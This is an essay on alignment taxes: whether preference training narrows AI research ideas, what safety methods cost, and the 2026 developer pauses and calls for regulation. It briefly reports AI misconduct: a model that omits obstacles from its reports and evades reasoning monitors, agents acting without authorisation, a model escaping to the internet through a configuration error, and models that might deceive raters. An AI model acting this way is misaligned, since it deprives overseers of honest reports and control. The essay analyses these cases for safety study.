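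Easy switching can also limit the loss, because a company that can change models by editing a line of code can send its brainstorming to one seller and everything else to another. The loss is much worse if customers move whole accounts. If companies with a specialist need bring in 20% of revenue and all of them move their whole accounts, the developer in the example ends up about 13% behind. Such moves seem more likely with bundled products, where one contract covers many uses.

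### Serving the small uses separately

Repairing the main model for the specialists raises the average only if it barely harms everyone else. Reducing the specialists' loss from 40% to 20% adds 0.4 points to the average. If the same change also cut the majority's gain from 10% to 9.5%, that would subtract 0.45 points, and the average would fall slightly.

A prompt or a second model avoids this problem because only the specialists use it. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. The trained model scored 0.943 out of 1 for coverage of seven research paradigms, compared with 0.738 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B without the training, a difference of roughly 1.4 paradigms. So reinforcement learning can widen a model's range of ideas if the developer rewards the right thing.

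A specialist model can also work alongside a general one. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) pairs an agent that writes and runs code with a small model that suggests what to try. In one comparison, training the small model by reinforcement learning raised the average score from 53.2 to 58.4, on a scale where 100 matches the best human entry.

Whether a second model is worth training depends on the developer's size. For OpenAI, 2% of revenue would be around $800 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of extra training. For a developer with a hundredth of OpenAI's revenue, it would be around $8 million, and that developer might reasonably leave specialist models to others.

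### Counting uses by influence

Developers already seem to prioritize uses by something other than how common they are. At a town hall in January 2026, a questioner raised complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. Altman replied that OpenAI had "screwed that up" after putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Yet Chatterji and colleagues found that writing dominated work-related use of ChatGPT, while programming made up a relatively small share of conversations.

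Revenue may explain some of this, because a lot of paid programming happens outside ChatGPT. Coding ability also helps a developer build its next model. Altman blamed limited bandwidth and didn't claim that good writing and good code are incompatible, so the episode is evidence about priorities rather than about a cost of human feedback.

Uses of a model can also be weighted by their influence on decisions. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. A company might use a single forecast to decide whether to build a $50 million factory, so a miscalibrated probability could cost it far more than a year's subscription. But the company bears that cost, and the model's developer loses money only if the company notices and leaves. Weighting by influence therefore makes these losses look more important for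 society, but not necessarily for competition.

The developer does bear the cost when its own researchers rely on the model.

### Could the loss compound through AI research?

Suppose that choosing what to try accounts for a tenth of research progress, and that narrower ideas make this part 20% less productive. Each new generation of models then improves 2% less than it could have. If nobody fixes the problem and each generation builds on the last, the developer has 98% of a rival's progress after one generation, 90% after five and 82% after ten. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that taxes could compound between generations in a similar way, though it discusses automated research on alignment.

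The calculation holds only if a lack of variety limits research. The best evidence that it can comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score is the fraction of the performance gap closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

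Each agent on that team began with a different, deliberately vague direction, which helped the team vary its approaches. According to Anthropic's summary, one direction was to use interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings), and another was to think about reweighting the data. A second team of nine had no assigned directions. Its agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, and they made slower progress and finished with a lower score.

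This is one comparison on one problem, and the agents could submit as many answers as they liked, which made it easier to tune their methods to the test. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production training system, the gain was small enough to be noise. Both teams also used the same chat model, so the experiment can't show that human feedback caused the crowding, though it does show a way to reduce it with very few resources.

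#### Does more variety produce better research?

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested two agent designs on 22 machine-learning competitions, using DeepSeek's R1. They deliberately reduced variety by changing the prompts to ask for similar ideas instead of different ones. The share of tasks on which an agent's first five drafts used at most two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one design and 8.4 for the other.

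About half of that drop came from two competitions. The agents with similar ideas kept trying the same language model, T5, and never got it to finish in time. The others sometimes failed with T5 too, but had other approaches to use instead. If an agent has a 50% chance of making any one approach work, trying five independent approaches gives it a 97% chance of making at least one work, while trying five versions of the same approach may leave it at 50%. This benefit of variety should shrink as agents get better at coding, although variety could still help them find better ideas.

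*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit overall. It compared six research agents, all running GPT-5.4, on 18 machine-learning problems. A simple agent that kept a change only if it improved the result scored 0.192, while the best agent, which searched many branches, scored 0.193. Across 324 runs, the number of distinct solutions an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final improvement (0.012).

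That correlation could hide a benefit within each problem, because it pools problems whose average improvement ranged from about 0.01 to 0.89. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier paper on the benchmark, found that among agents using the same language model, those with more varied exploration tended to do better.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the value of a broad search depends on the problem. The simple agent ranked first on problems where small changes often helped, but sixth where they rarely did. An agent that started simply and branched out only when it got stuck scored 0.208, higher than any of the original six. The researchers sorted the problems after seeing the results, so the finding needs another test. If it's right, a narrow range of ideas would hurt most once the easy improvements have run out, which may be true of much of the work on leading models.

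#### Are AI research ideas too narrow?

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared 219,655 research ideas generated by five language models with human papers in the same areas. The average distance was 0.554 between two AI ideas and 0.599 between two human papers. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, so using several models closed only about a third of the gap with human papers.

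AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers the agents started from, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers. Some of that gap probably comes from the comparison itself, because each AI idea started from five papers, while a human paper had to cite only one of the five to count as follow-on work.

A research team checking one idea at a time could easily miss this kind of narrowing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that every proposal can score as novel while the range of proposals narrows. The pattern isn't universal, though. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes the agents it examined as "methodologically diverse".

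#### Is human feedback to blame?

Little of this evidence is specific to human feedback. Research agents run on models that have also been trained on tasks with checkable answers, and that training can narrow exploration too. *BODHI* (2026) tested this with mazes. With illegal moves blocked, a model trained to imitate another model's text did about 60% better than one trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Without the block, the reinforcement-learning model was more accurate. Some of its loss of variety was therefore useful, because it had stopped making illegal moves, but it also explored fewer legal routes.

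*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose probabilities narrowed most in this kind of training were the worst calibrated, and that performance could keep improving without the narrowing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one way to limit this narrowing, which is to give a bonus for final answers that the model has rarely given before.

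Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs. Springer, Advani and colleagues report in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that larger models lose more variety this way. A loss that is harmless now could therefore matter more in the next generation of models, even if the developer never uses human feedback.

There is even less evidence on calibration. An overconfident agent might plausibly abandon a good idea after one bad result, or skip an experiment because it is too confident in its prediction, but none of these studies measures how much research time such mistakes waste.

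Developers have their own base models to fall back on. Wen and colleagues mention a carefully tuned prompt that Anthropic has used with its pretrained base models, so the company evidently still works with them. But the researchers chose a chat model for the agents, presumably because an agent has to follow instructions and use tools. A base model could still supply the rough ideas, as it does in BARE.

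### When a developer would change its training

A developer has little reason to give up human feedback over a loss that it can fix with a prompt, a second model or a different reward. Dropping human feedback would make sense only if all these fixes failed, perhaps because one agent needs to follow instructions and explore widely within the same long task. Dropping it would also have to restore the lost variety or calibration, which might not happen if training on checkable tasks had narrowed the model too.

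The loss would then have to outweigh everything that human feedback improves. It could do so if specialist customers left for a rival and took large accounts with them. It could also do so through its effect on the developer's own research, even without a rival product. But human feedback also makes research agents easier to direct, so the developer would first have to subtract that benefit from the loss.

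A small average loss from human-feedback training is most likely to become a large competitive disadvantage in AI research, mainly because the developer bears the whole loss and could carry it into the next model. The evidence that this is happening is weak. To test it well, researchers would build the same research agent from two versions of one model, with and without preference training, and give both the same tools and computing power. The test would have to run long enough for the agents to get past the easy improvements.

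## What the evidence implies for alignment-tax arguments in safety strategy

People who work on AI safety care about alignment taxes largely because a tax may decide whether developers adopt a method. One hopeful argument is that developers will align their models out of self-interest, without an agreement or a law. According to this argument, competition pushes developers to reject safety methods that put them at a large disadvantage, but human-feedback training puts them at little disadvantage or even helps them compete, and every leading developer uses it.

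The benefits of human feedback do seem to outweigh its drawbacks for most users. It is much less clear that developers will adopt other safety work for the same reason, or that human feedback will be enough to align more capable systems.

### Which methods a developer adopts alone

Even a developer with no rivals has a financial reason to avoid expensive alignment methods. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* points out that such a developer loses money if its model is less useful, and that each day of delay costs it sales to customers who would have paid for the unaligned version.

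A low alignment tax doesn't guarantee that developers will adopt a method. In small experiments, rewarding models for stating their confidence honestly appeared to carry a low tax, but customers rarely notice overconfidence, so developers have little reason to use these rewards.

Some safety measures are worth adopting only if rivals adopt them too. Suppose a two-month delay costs a developer $20 million in idle staff and computers, and saves it $30 million by preventing accidents. If its rivals don't wait, it also loses $50 million in sales to them and ends up $40 million worse off. If they all delay by agreement, none of them loses those sales and each ends up $10 million better off. Any one of them could still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so somebody has to check that they keep it.

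Human-feedback training doesn't have this problem. Customers prefer the trained model, so a developer loses sales by skipping the training.

### The case for a negative tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), researchers at the company AE Studio hope for more than a low tax. They would like a technique that makes AI both safe and so much more capable that anyone trying to build advanced AI, even a developer with no interest in safety, would have to use it.

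Besides human feedback, they cite OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did about four times better on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). They take this as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability. OpenAI published few details of o1's training, so something else may explain the improvement. Reasoning training can also make a model less safe, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

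The AE Studio team also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. That is some evidence that the two can go together, but not that any particular method has a negative alignment tax.

The post is more cautious than its title suggests. It says that human feedback "probably won't scale" and that robust techniques with a negative alignment tax don't exist yet.

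One commenter objects that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if a safe transformative AI (one powerful enough to reshape society) remains much harder to build than a dangerous one. The AE Studio team accepts this objection. It matters a lot for strategy because the popularity of chat models is evidence only about alignment work's average effect on usefulness.

Another commenter says developers should compare alignment work with the best other use of the same money. If $10 million spent on human feedback adds $15 million in revenue, but the same sum spent on a larger model would add $25 million, a developer that chooses human feedback gives up $10 million in revenue. The AE Studio team replies that some alignment techniques may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. This is plausible for human feedback, because labellers preferred the outputs of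 the smallest InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size.

### Did human feedback mainly speed up products?

Paul Christiano worked on human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, but he didn't expect the basic method to be sufficient. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that people will struggle to judge the consequences of a capable system's actions, and that the system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. He wanted to develop ways for AI to help people make these judgements. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that learning from expensive human evaluations was impractical, so he set out to show that the basic method worked.

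Critics say work on human feedback mainly made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano guesses that his work on human feedback and early language models shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days. He argues that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well commercially, and that others would have developed human feedback anyway.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of that to human feedback. The critic assumed total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would add only 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic expected a larger effect because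 much of the new money would go directly into building more general systems.

Christiano and the critic also disagree about whether OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without human feedback. Christiano thinks supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. The critic points to Sydney, Microsoft's often aggressive Bing chatbot, as an example of what happens without human feedback, and calls it "economically unviable". But that example relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

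Ouyang and colleagues' results fall somewhere between these views. Their labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on demonstrations, but perhaps not by enough to determine whether a product sells.

Neither view supports the hopeful argument much. If the critic is right, developers adopted human feedback because it let them sell chatbots, which is weak evidence about whether they will adopt safety methods that don't raise sales. If Christiano is right, much of the commercial benefit came from teaching models to hold a conversation, so the negative tax comes more from post-training in general than from human feedback.

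A negative alignment tax can also do harm, because a method that makes AI more profitable attracts investment, which leaves less time to solve the harder safety problems. Christiano replies that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. If the method took away only a few weeks, the practical experience with alignment was probably worth the lost time.

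### Whether the method aligns

A method can be affordable and still fail to align a model. Suppose human feedback makes every model 10% more valuable, and all developers use it, including on a model capable enough to deceive its raters. The raters would reward whatever looked good to them, so the model could still be dangerous.

Something similar may already happen on a small scale. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said that the model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely and "read less like AI". According to the model's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some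 tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A customer can see at once whether a spreadsheet follows instructions, but may never learn about an obstacle that the model left out of its report. Raters have the same difficulty, so human feedback could easily improve the spreadsheet without making the report more honest. However, OpenAI doesn't say that human feedback caused the omissions, and the model had presumably been through many other kinds of training.

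More serious failures have occurred. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents might have behaved worse without human-feedback training, but its widespread use hasn't prevented such incidents.

Christiano doesn't think the approach is bound to fail, because many of the predicted problems might appear only well beyond human-level ability and better feedback could help. He thinks it's an open question whether models will learn to deceive their overseers despite simple countermeasures, and that existing arguments can't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. But even a 50% chance of failure would be far too high for a strategy that relied on human feedback alone.

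### What alignment research could afford

If human feedback stops working, researchers will need something to replace it, and AI systems may do much of the research to find it. Leike argues that these systems could bear a performance tax of 10x or even 100x, although a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a product. A model doing alignment research doesn't have to win customers, and developers have good reason to share its findings.

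In Leike's example, the computing for automated alignment research would cost 1% of a new AI system's development budget before any alignment tax. A 1,000% tax would add ten times that amount, raising the cost to 11% of the budget, which would be expensive but possible.

If the tax is 10,000%, the same calculation gives a cost of 101% of the budget, so the developer would have to spend twice as much on every new generation. A tax that large is easier to accept if researchers need to find a lasting solution only once. A search that would cost $50 million without the tax would cost about $5 billion with it, which would be worth paying if society could raise the money in time.

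Current costs make such large taxes look affordable. The nine Claude agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment cost about $18,000, so even 100 times as much would be $1.8 million. But those agents worked on a problem whose results a program could score. On problems where people can't tell whether an answer is right, extra computing may just produce more convincing mistakes.

More spending also can't always make up for a lack of time. Leike warns that if alignment research can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, developers will need an agreement to slow down, which would be very hard to reach. In 2026 the leading companies faced a version of this problem.

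### Safety work that costs time

Anthropic used to promise to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

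Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer thinks it has that lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. This commitment is close to what the hopeful argument predicts for low-cost safeguards, but it also shows why the argument doesn't extend to long delays.

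Anthropic adopted some safeguards that customers had little reason to want. Anthropic (2026) says that it acted alone and "at reasonable costs" when it introduced protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It doubts that it could do the same for the strongest protections it had planned. One example is a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND considers this standard currently impossible to meet and likely to require help from national security agencies.

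OpenAI's decisions that autumn show that developers sometimes accept delays even when no law requires them. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and waited nearly two months to release GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

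But OpenAI had business reasons for both decisions. An agent that ignores the limits of its task is hard to sell, and one that gets out of a test environment can cause legal and political trouble for its developer. These cases are better evidence that companies will respond to visible failures than that they will pay to prevent failures that go unnoticed.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test, because no incident forced it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be about half its lead.

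The actual loss may be smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which makes up for some of the delay. But the company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow.

The sceptical Tech Trenches newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see when training starts. New products also kept appearing, and the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although a stock index was adding the company that day. But the newsletter accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic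 also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow it relative to its rivals.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Alignment and security researchers can use the model immediately. This gives alignment research a small head start, though Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

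Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60–90 days, four to six times the 14 days Anthropic has agreed to wait alone. The difference roughly indicates how much more delay a developer might accept if its rivals had to accept it too. The estimate is rough because Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, and because supporting a law is easier than obeying one.

### From voluntary delays to law

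Amodei thinks costly practices can spread to some extent without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. This could work even for safety measures that customers don't value. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first policy. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, which is a poor trade if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

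Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block a model's training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's.

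These companies know a lot about what safety costs them, so their requests for regulation are evidence against the idea that self-interest will be enough. They also have something to gain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs much more easily than smaller developers can. A company that would gain from such rules might say voluntary action had failed even if it hadn't.

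The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Such agreements also carry a legal risk. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an exemption from antitrust law, while Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

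How much coordination is needed depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If the slowdown had to last five years, Anthropic's six weeks would be about 2% of it, and no developer could slow down for the rest without losing its place to a rival.
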